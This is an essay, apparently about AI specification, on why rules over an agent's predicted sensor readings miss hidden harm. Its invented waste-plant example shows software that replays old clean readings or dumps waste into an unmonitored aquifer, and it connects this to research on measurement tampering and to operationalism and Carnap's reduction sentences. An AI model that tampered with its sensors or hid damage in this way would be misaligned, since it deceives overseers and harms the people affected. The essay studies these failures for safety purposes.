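# Constraints on Predicted Observations and Hidden Harm

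## What does it mean to constrain an agent only through what it expects to observe?

A constraint on predicted observations is a rule that accepts or rejects an agent's plan according to what the agent expects its own sensors to show. An agent is any system that chooses actions based on what it has sensed, such as a robot arm or a program that runs a factory. Many agents plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and then picking one. A designer who wants to limit that choice would naturally define the limits in terms of sensor readings, because they are the agent's only source of information about the world. But people care about a water gauge's reading because they want clean water, and a plan can produce a clean reading while the water is dirty.

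### The set-up

The standard picture is a loop. At each step, the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the sensors deliver an observation. The observation may not reveal the state. For example, a camera pointed at a cupboard shows the door but not what is inside. The history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations up to some time. The latent state is the part of the world, or of a model of the world, that the agent cannot observe directly and has to infer.

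This loop is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It uses two sets of probabilities. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(o | s) is the chance that state s produces observation o.

An agent uses its world model to predict what follows from its actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) acknowledges that researchers have no consensus on what a world model is. It argues that a world model should not just predict pixels but represent hidden states, how they give rise to observations, and how actions change them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the model is just a probability distribution over histories. It gives, for instance, the chance of seeing Bud's Diner on the right after driving down a certain street. Such a model can predict well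 without containing anything recognisable as a state of the world.

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a set of instructions for choosing each action in light of the observations so far. Put a plan into the world model and out comes the observation law, the probability distribution over observation sequences that the model predicts for that plan. For a fixed sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T in a POMDP it is

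P(o₁, …, o_T | a₁, …, a_T) = Σ P(s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × O(o₁ | s₁) × … × T(s_T | s_T₋₁, a_T) × O(o_T | s_T),

where the sum runs over every possible course of states s₀, …, s_T. In words: take each course that the hidden states might follow, multiply its probability by the probability that it would produce these observations, and add up the results. The states disappear in the addition. Two plans can lead through very different states and still arrive at the same totals, and an observation-only constraint, which accepts or rejects a plan by its observation law alone, then has to treat them alike.

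### A plant with one sensor

The following example and its numbers are invented. A chemical plant run by software must dispose of liquid waste. A single sensor in the river downstream reads either clean or dirty. The software can choose from three plans.

| Plan | Predicted chance of a clean reading | Chance of real damage |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Dump it in the river and replay old readings | 1.00 | 0.95 |
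| Dump it in an aquifer that no sensor reaches | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Treatment and the aquifer plan fall short of 1.00 by the same amount because a farm upstream occasionally spills something into the river. The replay plan does not fall short, because nothing that happens in the river can change a recording.

If the designers require a clean reading with probability at least 0.95, all three plans pass. The choice then depends on whatever else the software is optimizing for, and if that is low cost, treatment is presumably the first plan it drops. Raising the minimum to 0.99 makes matters worse, because it rules out both the treatment plan and the aquifer plan and leaves only the one that poisons the river and hides it. No minimum allows treatment and excludes the other two.

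Suppose that the designers drop the threshold and have the software make the chance of a clean reading as high as possible. It picks the replay, which raises that chance by two percentage points. If clean readings also earn the software its reward, it is a reward maximiser, an agent that plans to make its future reward signal as high as possible. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the general danger: a planner that selects for outcomes predicted to look good may be unable to tell good outcomes from ones where something has corrupted the measurements. ARC worries most about cases where tampering is easier than doing the job. In the plant, tampering also scores higher than doing the job perfectly, because honest work doesn't change the farms upstream.

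### Tampering and damage that nothing measures

The two dumping plans do about equal harm, and both would pass an inspection of the readings, but they go wrong in different ways. The replay plan is a case of sensor tampering, which is action that breaks the usual link between the readings and what they are meant to measure. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system subverts several measurements at once to make the outcome appear good. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes this from a related failure in which a system rewrites its own reward function. The replay plan leaves the scoring software as designed and falsifies only its input.

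An agent can change a sensor without tampering with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent alters what it sees whenever it turns its head, which is usually harmless. They write the observation as o = O(s; θ), where s is the features of the world that matter to the task and θ is the link between those features and the sensor. The agent's actions can change θ as well as s, and tampering means pushing θ outside the range the designers intended. A technician who lifts the river sensor out for cleaning keeps θ inside that range, but a program that feeds the sensor last year's data pushes θ outside it.

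Much of the theory of rational agents leaves this possibility out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the agent in this theory to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Real agents and their sensors are part of the world the agents act on. The plant's software can reach the sensor's data line for much the same reason it can reach the waste valves.

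The aquifer plan involves no tampering. The river is clean, and the sensor reads it correctly. This is unobserved damage, meaning harm that no working sensor responds to. In the notation above, s gets worse but O(s; θ) stays the same, with θ well within its intended range. Protecting the sensor from interference would stop the replay but not this plan. The term hidden harm covers both tampering that conceals harm and damage that nothing measures.

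Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a case close to unobserved damage. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter that could override the arm's default behaviour was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one filter on an ordinary colour camera and another on both a colour and an infrared camera. Over 20 trials, the filter with both cameras always lifted the pan in time, while the filter with only the colour camera failed in 85% of them. It failed because a colour picture carries little information about heat, although overheated wax has often visibly begun to melt. Nobody had interfered with anything. The team estimated that the colour picture removed about 22% of the uncertainty over whether the wax was too hot and the infrared picture removed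 about 80%, whereas in the limiting case of the aquifer the observations remove none.

### Four places to write a rule

A designer who wants to forbid both dumping plans could define the rule over the observation law, the history, the model's latent state, or the world. People easily confuse these because "the water must be clean" could mean any of them in ordinary speech.

A rule over the observation law need not be as crude as a threshold. It could demand that readings vary from day to day in the normal way, or that a dirty reading turn clean within a week. What makes it an observation-only constraint is that two plans with the same predicted readings always get the same answer. The blog post *Against rewards over observations* gives a simple illustration of what that costs: even an ideal judge could not say whether an all-black camera image is good or bad, since very different situations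 produce it. (The post's author no longer endorses it, on the ground that it misdescribes how reward works in training. The point about images does not depend on that.)

A history constraint may also depend on the actions taken. For example, "Reject any plan that opens the aquifer valve" rules out the aquifer plan, and a similar rule against replaying old data rules out the replay plan. An observation-utility agent, which scores whole predicted histories with its current utility function, can also take its own actions into account. But a history contains only commands and readings. It includes the command to open valve 7 but not where the liquid went afterwards, so somebody has to know in advance which valves matter.

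A latent-state specification is a goal or constraint over the hidden states of the world model. For the plant, it might be "chance of damage to the river or the groundwater below 0.05". If the model has variables for both and its estimates match the right-hand column of the table, this rule allows treatment and rules out both kinds of dumping. The designer can refer to the groundwater directly, without listing every combination of valves that would spoil it. This doesn't give the agent extra evidence, since, as Everitt and colleagues note, its belief about the hidden state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises.

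The rule that the designer actually cares about applies to the physical world: the real groundwater must stay clean. Software cannot check that rule directly and can only check a model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's internal state need not equal the physical state. The model builds its internal state from the history, and the result may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The paper warns that a planner that finds no violations in its model can still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. If the plant's engineers train its model on river data alone, for example, the model may have no variable for groundwater, and the latent-state rule would then have nothing to refer to. Kim and colleagues call such gaps "unknown unknowns" and contrast them with the older practice in robotics, where an engineer lists the state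 variables by hand and the system at least represents its uncertainty about each one.

### Why designers want rules over observations

Rules over readings can miss a lot, but people defend them because they are very practical, partly because designers can check them against data. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001), one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and reward), argues that an AI system can maintain knowledge only so far as it can verify that knowledge for itself. He complains of databases that contain "Birds have wings" but have no way to find out whether it is true. Proponents of operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the operations that measure it, had applied a similar standard to scientific concepts long before. A predicted reading meets Sutton's standard very well, because the system can compare it with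 the reading that arrives. But this tests only the prediction of the reading, and the replay plan passes perfectly because the model predicts a clean reading every time and always receives one.

Observations also supply many training signals. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want agents to learn from "grounded rewards", signals that come from the environment and not from a human expert's prior judgement of an action. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a climate scientist's assistant from carbon dioxide levels. They argue that an agent which learns only from experts' prior judgements will never find a strategy that the experts undervalue. Developers often have no alternative to observations because, as Roger and colleagues observe, they frequently lack direct access to the outcome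 they want, so they check whether a program passes its tests instead of whether it always behaves as intended. Silver and Sutton foresee that some signals will be badly chosen, and they propose using users' reported satisfaction to adjust the choice. That would help with many mistakes but not much with the aquifer, because users' reports are observations too, and townspeople who have not heard about the dumping will report that they are satisfied.

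Another advantage of rules over observations is that they need no agreed description of the world. A rule over hidden states requires somebody to decide first what those states are, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it a strong assumption that an agent knows them. Predictive state representations avoid this assumption. They describe the present situation entirely by the probabilities of future observations under various sequences of actions, with no latent state. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) argues that such models should be easier to learn from data for that reason, and Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, report that this is still the general opinion. Rules over observations are also easier for people to agree on. Two hydrologists who disagree about how the groundwater flows can quickly agree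 on whether the river sensor read clean. It is harder for them to agree on whether waste in the aquifer will reach a well, and the river sensor can't help them answer that question.

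## What did operationalists claim, and what went wrong?

Two hydrologists who disagree about groundwater can ask what test would settle the matter, such as drilling a well and testing the water. Operationalists turned this sensible habit into a theory of meaning. If they were right, nobody could coherently describe harm that no measurement could detect. Most philosophers had turned against the theory by the middle of the twentieth century, and many of their objections also apply to the case of the waste plant.

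### Bridgman's rule

The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave operationalism its classic statement in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Hasok Chang's survey *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the theory partly to a practical problem. In his laboratory, Bridgman studied matter at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before him, and all the existing gauges broke down. He had to invent a succession of new measures and ask what the numbers from each one meant.

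Einstein supplied the other motive. Physicists had assumed that any two events, however far apart, either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how anyone would find out. For distant events, he proposed sending a beam of light from each to the point midway between them and checking whether the beams arrive together. By this test, whether the events count as simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have been ready for this discovery if they had asked earlier how simultaneity is measured. To spare them another such shock, he laid down a general rule that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Newton had written of an absolute time that flows evenly regardless of what clocks show. Under Bridgman's rule, the phrase "absolute time" has no meaning, because no operation measures such a time.

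Bridgman's main example was length. To find the length of a house, you lay a rod along it repeatedly and count. Even this takes care, since the rod must be at its standard temperature and must not be a magnet. Surveyors who measure large pieces of land use angles between beams of light instead, and they assume that light travels in straight lines. Nobody can measure the distance to a star with a rod. At the other extreme, physicists calculated the diameter of an electron by solving the equations of electrodynamics, which were in doubt at that scale. Bridgman concluded that these procedures define different concepts, which strictly should have different names. He let physicists keep the single word "length" where two procedures overlap and agree, but only for convenience, and he warned that better instruments might one day show that the results differ.

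Bridgman applied the same test to questions, holding that a question has meaning only if some operation could answer it. The mathematician Clifford had wondered whether everything in the solar system, rulers included, might be changing size together as it moves through space. No ruler could reveal this change, so Bridgman considered the question meaningless.

Drilling a well could show whether the aquifer is poisoned, even though the plant's only sensor is in the river. The question "Is the aquifer poisoned?" therefore passes Bridgman's test, which requires only that some operation could answer it. His theory allows that the groundwater may be poisoned while the sensor reads clean. A definition of harm that mentions only the installed sensors is much narrower than anything he proposed.

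### Hunger in hours

Physicists mostly followed Bridgman only as far as common sense would have taken them anyway, but psychologists went further. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes how the philosopher Herbert Feigl arrived at Harvard in 1930 and drew the psychologists' attention to the ideas of Bridgman, their own colleague. One of the psychologists, Edwin Boring, had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. His student S. S. Stevens became the most aggressive promoter of "operationism", as psychologists called it. Stevens held that, for science, having an experience means reacting differently to different things, because an experimenter can record reactions. This suited the behaviourists, who wanted to replace reports of private experience with public data, but it appalled Bridgman, who thought that only the person performing an operation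 could check that it had gone as intended. By 1936 Bridgman was saying privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens.

Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as time since last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed a way to control it in his experiments. In a more elaborate version, he proposed withholding food from a rat for a set number of hours and counting how often it would cross an electrified grid to eat. With enough data, an experimenter could plot crossings against hours and then read a rat's "food-demand" off the curve, even when nothing in its behaviour revealed the demand. Green objects that the number of crossings depends on the rat's tolerance of electric shock as well as its need for food. He adds that nobody would relate hours to crossings unless they were interested in some inner state that links the two. Late in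 life, Tolman admitted that he had drawn such inner variables mainly from his own experience.

### A measure that cannot be wrong

Suppose the plant's designers follow Tolman's example and define clean water as water that the river sensor reads as clean. Under the replay plan, the sensor line delivers "clean", so the water is clean by that definition.

The philosopher Donald Gillies stated the general problem in 1972. If a measuring procedure fully defines a concept, it is pointless to ask whether the procedure is valid, because it is valid by convention. An engineer who complains that somebody tampered with the sensor means that the readings no longer match the condition of the water. But if the readings define that condition, there is nothing else for them to match. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, a strict operationalist has no s apart from the readings, so there is nothing for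 the link θ to connect them to.

Bridgman has a good reply to this, which is that an operation is something people do, and it includes the precautions they take. Someone who measures a house with a rod that heat has expanded has not measured its length properly. On this view, the replay plan never measures the water at all, because playing back a recording does not test the river. But the reply doesn't help an observation-only constraint, because such a constraint ignores how the readings were produced.

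Operationalism also leaves someone to decide which precautions matter. Bridgman said that a full list of precautions for using a ruler would fill a large treatise. In 1928 L. J. Russell pointed out that scientists regularly call one operation better than another. Schlesinger (1967) explains in *Operationalism* that this was damaging because the comparison makes sense only in relation to something over and above the operations. When the plant's engineers replace a sensor clogged with algae, they are correcting inaccurate readings of the water, not changing the definition of "clean".

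### One concept per sensor

Carl Hempel, a leading philosopher of science, complained in 1966 that Bridgman's caution would multiply concepts endlessly, with a separate length for each way of measuring length and a separate temperature for each kind of thermometer. Hempel argued that scientists try to cover many phenomena with a few connected concepts, and that they often revise how they measure something after discovering new laws about it. They cannot make such revisions if they have defined the thing by the old measurement.

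Green, developing a point of Russell's, imagines a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest that both read 37. Nobody would think the coincidence important. But if each procedure defines its own concept, agreement between two rulers measuring the same chest should be no more important.

Suppose there is a second sensor in the river, a little downstream of the first, and the upper sensor reads clean while the lower one reads dirty. An engineer would suspect a fault or interference and investigate. A strict operationalist would see no conflict to explain, because the first sensor measures clean-by-sensor-one, the second measures clean-by-sensor-two, and both readings are correct. Disagreement between instruments is often the first clue that something has gone wrong, but a strict operationalist can't use it as one.

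Some later operationists asked for several converging measures. *Operationism again* replies that people can treat different measurements as measuring one thing only if they regard the concept as somehow separate from the measuring. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, observed that "I am hungry" might be translated as "I have not eaten for a long time" or as "That food makes my mouth water", and that these translations are not synonymous.

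Bridgman's caution deserves some credit. Chang notes that critics tended to assume that the various procedures measure one thing, while Bridgman wanted someone to show that they do. That would be a reasonable demand at the plant. If the upper sensor responds to acids and the lower one to heavy metals, both could be working perfectly, and the managers would still be wrong to treat a clean reading from either as proof that the water is safe.

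### Pain without signs

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, attacked logical behaviourism, a close relative of operationalism. Its original thesis was that all talk about mental events can be translated into talk about actual and possible behaviour. Putnam compared pain to a disease. After researchers found that a virus caused polio, doctors said that some patients with every symptom had not had polio. If "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, an earlier doctor who suspected that such a patient did not have polio would have been contradicting himself. Putnam thought it more sensible to say that the word had always referred to whatever normally caused the symptoms. In his view, pain is likewise a cause of wincing and groaning, so talk about pain cannot be translated into talk about the behaviour it causes.

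He then imagined people who feel pain but show less and less of it. The "super-spartans" have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they will mention in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. After millions of years, their children are born with the same self-control. The "super-super-spartans" will not even admit to pain and pretend not to know the word, though they still suffer and know that they do. If this story is free of contradiction, "X is in pain" implies nothing about X's behaviour, not even about how X would normally or probably behave.

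Pollution normally causes dirty readings on the plant's sensor, much as pain normally causes groaning. The replay plan suppresses those readings, as the super-super-spartans suppress signs of pain, whereas the aquifer plan produces no dirty readings to suppress. Neither plan involves a contradiction, so the meaning of "polluted" can't make a clean reading proof that the water is clean. Philosophers looked for links between theoretical terms and observations that were weaker than translation. These included Carnap's reduction sentences, which tie a term to observations only under stated test conditions, and Craig's theorem, a result in logic about removing theoretical terms from a theory.

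A behaviourist might answer that nobody could ever detect the super-super-spartans' pain, so the story is empty. Putnam replied that although their behaviour would not reveal it, scientists might still examine their brains and discover waves that a simple code turns into English sentences complaining of pain. It would then be hard to think of a likely explanation other than pain. He allowed that further evidence could overturn this explanation, for instance if a second kind of wave decoded into boasts about faking the first.

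Putnam made a similar point about a favourite classroom example of a meaningless hypothesis, that everything doubled in length overnight. If the speed of light did not double as well, light would seem to have slowed to half its speed by morning, and a clever physicist would probably work out what had happened. A second instrument can often detect what the first cannot. Putnam could introduce new instruments as his argument needed them, but an observation-only constraint is limited to the predicted output of the sensors the agent has.

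### Operational definitions as working tools

By 1938 Bridgman was describing his claim that meanings are synonymous with operations as "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He counted calculations as "paper-and-pencil" operations and allowed a concept to connect with instruments indirectly. In 1953 he told a symposium that he had created a Frankenstein that had got away from him.

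Part of this was already in the 1927 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy highlights a little-known passage in which Bridgman discussed things we cannot sense directly, such as the stress inside a solid body. He wrote that some of them can be reached by several physically distinct operations, and suggested that this is what we mean by calling them real. Groundwater pollution would easily meet this criterion, since it can be found by a chemist in a well sample or by a farmer in sick cattle.

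Critics complained that the softened doctrine had little content left. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that it is trivial if thoughts and calculations count as operations, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do. But a more modest version has survived as advice about research. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists who gave operational definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying" how they would use a term, by naming the signs they would rely on for the time being. In *Operationism in Psychology*, Feest treats concepts rather than theories as central to understanding how psychologists investigate. In an interview with the magazine editor Jon Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she gives the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal.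 They needed a working definition like this before they could find out what they were studying. On this reading, Tolman's use of hours without food makes good sense as a way to start an experiment.

Chang defends operational thinking as a discipline for extending a concept to new conditions. His example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who needed to measure heat in kilns so hot that mercury vaporised and glass melted. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks when fired and based a temperature scale on the shrinkage. Converted to Fahrenheit, the scale put his air-furnace at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell objected that it placed the melting point of silver four and a half times higher than red heat, although anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. Daniell could make this objection from experience with heated metal, without a theory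 of heat. People who live near the plant could challenge the river sensor in the same way. If the fish are dying, they have reason to doubt a clean reading, even without a better sensor.

This depends on people who can notice that an indicator has gone wrong and change it. The plant's engineers may treat the sensor as an indicator they can revise, but the planning software receives only the rule they wrote down. If the rule is "clean reading with probability at least 0.99", it gives the software no grounds for revising it when a reading is replayed.

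### Construct validity

Psychologists developed their own account of how a measure can fail. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests of qualities such as anxiety, for which no single observable result is the final standard. They called such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures it. In one of their examples, a researcher who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not treat it as equivalent to hours since feeding, because an animal that has spent those hours running needs more food than one that has spent them asleep.

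Cronbach and Meehl explained the procedure with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This could mean that X measures anxiety or that it measures academic ambition. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class, which makes ambition look unlikely. The anxiety reading is supported by a web of laws, some connecting anxiety to things people can observe and some connecting it to other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl called this web a nomological network. They insisted that it must connect to observation somewhere, but they did not think that the construct could be reduced to the observations.

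The network can even give people reason to reject the measure it started from. People first judged temperature by touch, but now they trust the thermometer over their fingers. Early intelligence tests were accepted because the scores agreed with teachers' opinions, but by 1955, if a student scored high and three teachers were unimpressed, a psychologist would ask what had misled the teachers. Neither reversal would make sense if touch had defined temperature or teachers' opinions had defined intelligence.

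Their remarks on coaching come closest to sensor tampering. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and schoolwork alike, the rise counts in favour of the test, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of ability. They also mention studies that compare people's scores when they are told to tell the truth with their scores when they are told to look good to an employer. A large difference limits how far anyone can trust the test. Years of good agreement between the river sensor and laboratory samples would resemble the scores of people telling the truth. Software that searches for the plan most likely to produce a clean reading is like the job applicant. The old agreement may not last under such software, and somebody has to compare the readings with the water to find out.

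### What an observation-only constraint has to assume

A designer can write an observation-only constraint without believing Bridgman's slogan. They can think that whether water is clean depends on its chemistry, know that the sensor is fallible, and still write a rule over its readings for lack of anything better. The reading is then an indicator in Feest's sense, and hidden harm is one way it can mislead.

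A designer who says that the rule excludes hidden harm has more to defend. The designer could define harm as bad readings, but Bridgman's own operationalism doesn't support that definition. It counts testing the well as an operation and expects people to measure properly, so an engineer can say that both dumping plans foul the water. The designer would need a much cruder doctrine, on which "clean" means that the installed sensors deliver the signal for clean, however the signal arises. This doctrine excludes hidden harm only by definition, and the people who drink from the aquifer still fall ill.

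The alternative is the empirical claim that, for every plan the software might find, real damage would change the predicted readings enough to break the rule. This claim needs no theory of meaning, but it is about construct validity, so nobody can state it without referring to the water separately from the readings. In some plants it could well be true. If all the waste had to leave through one pipe, past a sensor that the software could not touch, any serious dumping would produce dirty readings and a simple threshold would catch it. The plant with a replay line and an aquifer valve does not meet these conditions.

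## Can claims about hidden things be translated into claims about observations?

If someone could translate every claim about the water into a claim about readings, a designer could describe harm in ordinary words and then give the software an equivalent rule over observations. From the 1920s to the 1950s, empiricist philosophers looked for this kind of translation. They wanted to keep talk of electrons and magnetic fields while discarding talk that no experience could support or undermine, and they hoped translation would separate the two. They failed to translate even claims about ordinary objects such as doorknobs. But they did learn how to remove a theory's terms for hidden things without losing any of its predictions about observations, and the result looks a lot like an observation law.

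### The match that nobody put in water

Even an ordinary word like "soluble" is hard to define in terms of observations. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), Rudolf Carnap considered the obvious definition, that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever anyone puts it in water. He then applied it to a wooden match that had been completely burnt without ever being put in water. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The "if" part is never true of the match, because nobody put it in water and now nobody can, so the match wrongly counts as soluble under this definition.

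Carnap's repair was to move the test condition to the front:

- Definition: Soluble(x) ↔ for every time t, (InWater(x, t) → Dissolves(x, t))
- Reduction sentence: for every time t, InWater(x, t) → (Soluble(x) ↔ Dissolves(x, t))

According to the second line, if you put a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The line doesn't cover things that nobody puts in water. Carnap called this gap a region of indeterminateness and thought that scientists could shrink it by adding laws. One such law is that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so by this law the match is insoluble too. But if nobody has tested any piece of a substance, the question stays open. Carnap thought that scientists would not want to settle it by decree, counting every untested thing as soluble or every untested thing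 as insoluble, because they would have to revoke the decree as soon as they learned more.

Reduction sentences also let one term have several tests. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, the swing of a magnetic needle or the silver it deposits from a solution, and each method gets its own sentence. Together, these sentences imply that a certain swing goes with a certain amount of silver, which is a factual claim. This is an improvement on Bridgman, who would have had a separate concept for each method, because a disagreement between two tests now shows that something is wrong.

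At the plant, one reduction sentence might be "If a chemist samples the aquifer, then it is polluted if and only if the sample is contaminated." Under the aquifer plan no chemist takes a sample, so this sentence gives no verdict. An engineer could extend it with a law about similar waste in similar rock, but only if somebody has tested a similar aquifer elsewhere. (Some things also change when people test them, which is a further difficulty.)

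The replay plan causes a worse problem for the sentence "If the sensor line delivers a reading, then the river is polluted if and only if the reading is dirty." The line does deliver a reading, and the reading is clean, so the sentence falsely implies that the river is not polluted. By 1956, Carnap allowed for cases like this. As Hempel (1958) explains in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Carnap held that such rules apply only on the tacit understanding that the environment is in a normal state. For example, a magnetic needle reveals the current in a nearby wire, but not during a magnetic storm. Carnap concluded that observations are in general never conclusive for the theoretical terms of science.

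Reduction sentences are therefore a weak guarantee. In *Carnap on empirical significance*, Lutz (2017) considers it almost trivial to require that scientists be able to introduce a term by such sentences. The term "polluted" meets this requirement once someone can test one sample of water somewhere, but that gives the plant's neighbours no information about their own well.

### Chisholm's doorknob

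The Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis attempted a more ambitious translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he held that a statement about the real world is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of statements about what someone would experience, or would probably experience, if they had certain sensations and did certain things. In his best-known example, given in the New World Encyclopedia, "There is a doorknob in front of me" was supposed to entail that if I seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach out and grasp it, then in all probability I will feel it.

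Roderick Chisholm replied to Lewis in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948). He relied on the rule that if P entails Q, then P combined with any other statement still entails Q. Suppose that there is a doorknob in front of me, and add that I am paralysed from the neck down and hallucinate reaching for things. I might seem to see the doorknob and seem to grasp it, yet have no chance of feeling it. The two statements are consistent, and together they make Lewis's prediction false, so the statement that there is a doorknob does not entail the prediction by itself. You can restore the entailment by stipulating that my nerves and muscles are in order, but that is another claim about physical things, which must also be translated into claims about observations.

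The argument works just as well with the plant's sensor in place of the perceiver:

- P: The river is polluted.
- Q: If the software reads the sensor line, it will very probably get a dirty reading.
- Added statement: The line carries a recording of last year's clean readings.

P and the added statement can both be true, and in that case Q is false, so P does not entail Q. "The river is polluted and the sensor is intact" comes much closer to entailing Q. But "the sensor is intact" is a claim about a probe and a cable. A designer who wanted to translate it into readings would need another instrument to check the cable, and would have to assume that this instrument was intact too.

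Lewis could be defended by pointing to the words "in all probability", since probabilities change with information. A polluted river can make a dirty reading likely even if a polluted river with a recording on the line does not, just as smoke makes fire likely unless the smoke is known to come from a stage machine. This is a fair point about ordinary evidence, but it is little use to a designer. The software predicts a plan's results from the whole plan, including the replay, so it has Chisholm's awkward extra statement whenever it considers tampering.

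Lewis rejected the objection in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948), but wrote that if Chisholm was right, Lewis's own type of empiricism would be "altogether indefensible" and nothing would be left but scepticism. He was probably right about his empiricism, but scepticism does not follow, because evidence can support a claim without being equivalent to it. For example, a clean reading from a sensor that nobody has reason to distrust is good evidence of clean water.

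### Testing beliefs in groups

Chisholm's point about the perceiver is an instance of a more general one that the physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics separately from the theory around it. One of his examples was Foucault's experiment on light. Physicists who thought that light consisted of particles had predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the whole group of assumptions behind the prediction, without showing which of them was false. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine extended this to all our beliefs about the external world. He argued that we test these beliefs against experience as a group, and that people can keep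 any one of them if they revise enough of the others. Philosophers call this view holism.

An engineer who expects a dirty reading after a spill is assuming that the waste entered the river, that it flowed past the sensor, that the probe responds to that chemical and that the line carries live data. If the reading comes back clean, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the engineer cannot work out which by logic alone. Software that has to produce a clean reading can do so by making any one of them false. It can keep the waste out of the river, send it around the sensor, switch to a chemical that the probe misses, or replace the live data. An observation-only constraint accepts all four solutions if they lead to the same predicted readings, although only the first protects the river.

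### How to remove the hidden terms

If a theory's claims are tested against observation as a group, perhaps a philosopher could remove every reference to hidden things from the group at once. Logicians found two ways to do this. An invented theory with two axioms shows how they work. Let W mean that the plant dumps waste on a given day, R that the sensor reads "dirty" that day, and D that the river is damaged that day. People can observe W and R, but not D.

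1. On every day, if W then D.
2. On every day, if D then R.

It follows that on every day, if W then R. This consequence does not mention damage.

In 1953 the logician William Craig published a general method for removing hidden terms from a theory. The method mechanically lists everything that follows from the theory, then crosses out every theorem that contains a hidden term. The remaining theorems are all the theory's consequences for observation. They are not yet a usable set of axioms, because the list is endless and someone checking whether a particular sentence is on it might wait forever. Craig therefore replaced the nth remaining theorem with n copies of itself joined by "and". To check a candidate, you count the copies and look at that place in the list. In the toy theory, Craig's axioms amount to "if W then R" and an endless series of restatements and logical truths. The method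 always gives infinitely many axioms, and Craig said that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

Frank Ramsey had devised a tidier method in 1929. Join the axioms into one sentence, put a variable X wherever the hidden term appears, and write "there is some property X such that" at the front:

∃X [on every day, (W → X) and (X → R)]

The theory's Ramsey sentence is the claim that there is some property that every dumping day has and that only dirty-reading days have. It has the same consequences for observation as the original theory, including "if W then R", but it is a weaker claim. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* compares the difference to that between "I have one million euros" and "There is somebody who has one million euros". Suppose that the plant's waste is harmless but contains a dye that the sensor reacts to. The theory is then false, because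 dumping does no damage, but the Ramsey sentence is still true, because "the water is tinted" meets both conditions on X.

Both methods leave some questions about damage open. Suppose that over ten days the plant dumps waste on days 1 to 3, and the sensor reads dirty on days 1 to 5 and clean on days 6 to 10. The axioms require damage on days 1 to 3 and rule it out on days 6 to 10. They leave open whether there was damage on days 4 and 5, so four different damage records fit the log. If you add either "there was damage on day 4" or "there was no damage on day 4" to the theory and then form the Ramsey sentence, the result is true. Because of this feature, which Ramsey noticed, his method cannot translate single claims about hidden things. The original theory does not settle what happened on day 4 either, but it has a word for damage, so someone who found a dead fish from day 4 could use the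 theory to say what the fish was evidence of.

The toy theory rules out damage on days with clean readings, but only because its second axiom leaves out tampering. A more realistic axiom is "if D and I, then R", where I means that the sensor is intact, which is also hidden. With this change, the theory has no consequences for observation except truths of logic. Any log is consistent with the axioms, because the sensor could have been broken on all ten days. Craig's method then produces only logical truths, and the Ramsey sentence is a logical truth too.

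### The theoretician's dilemma

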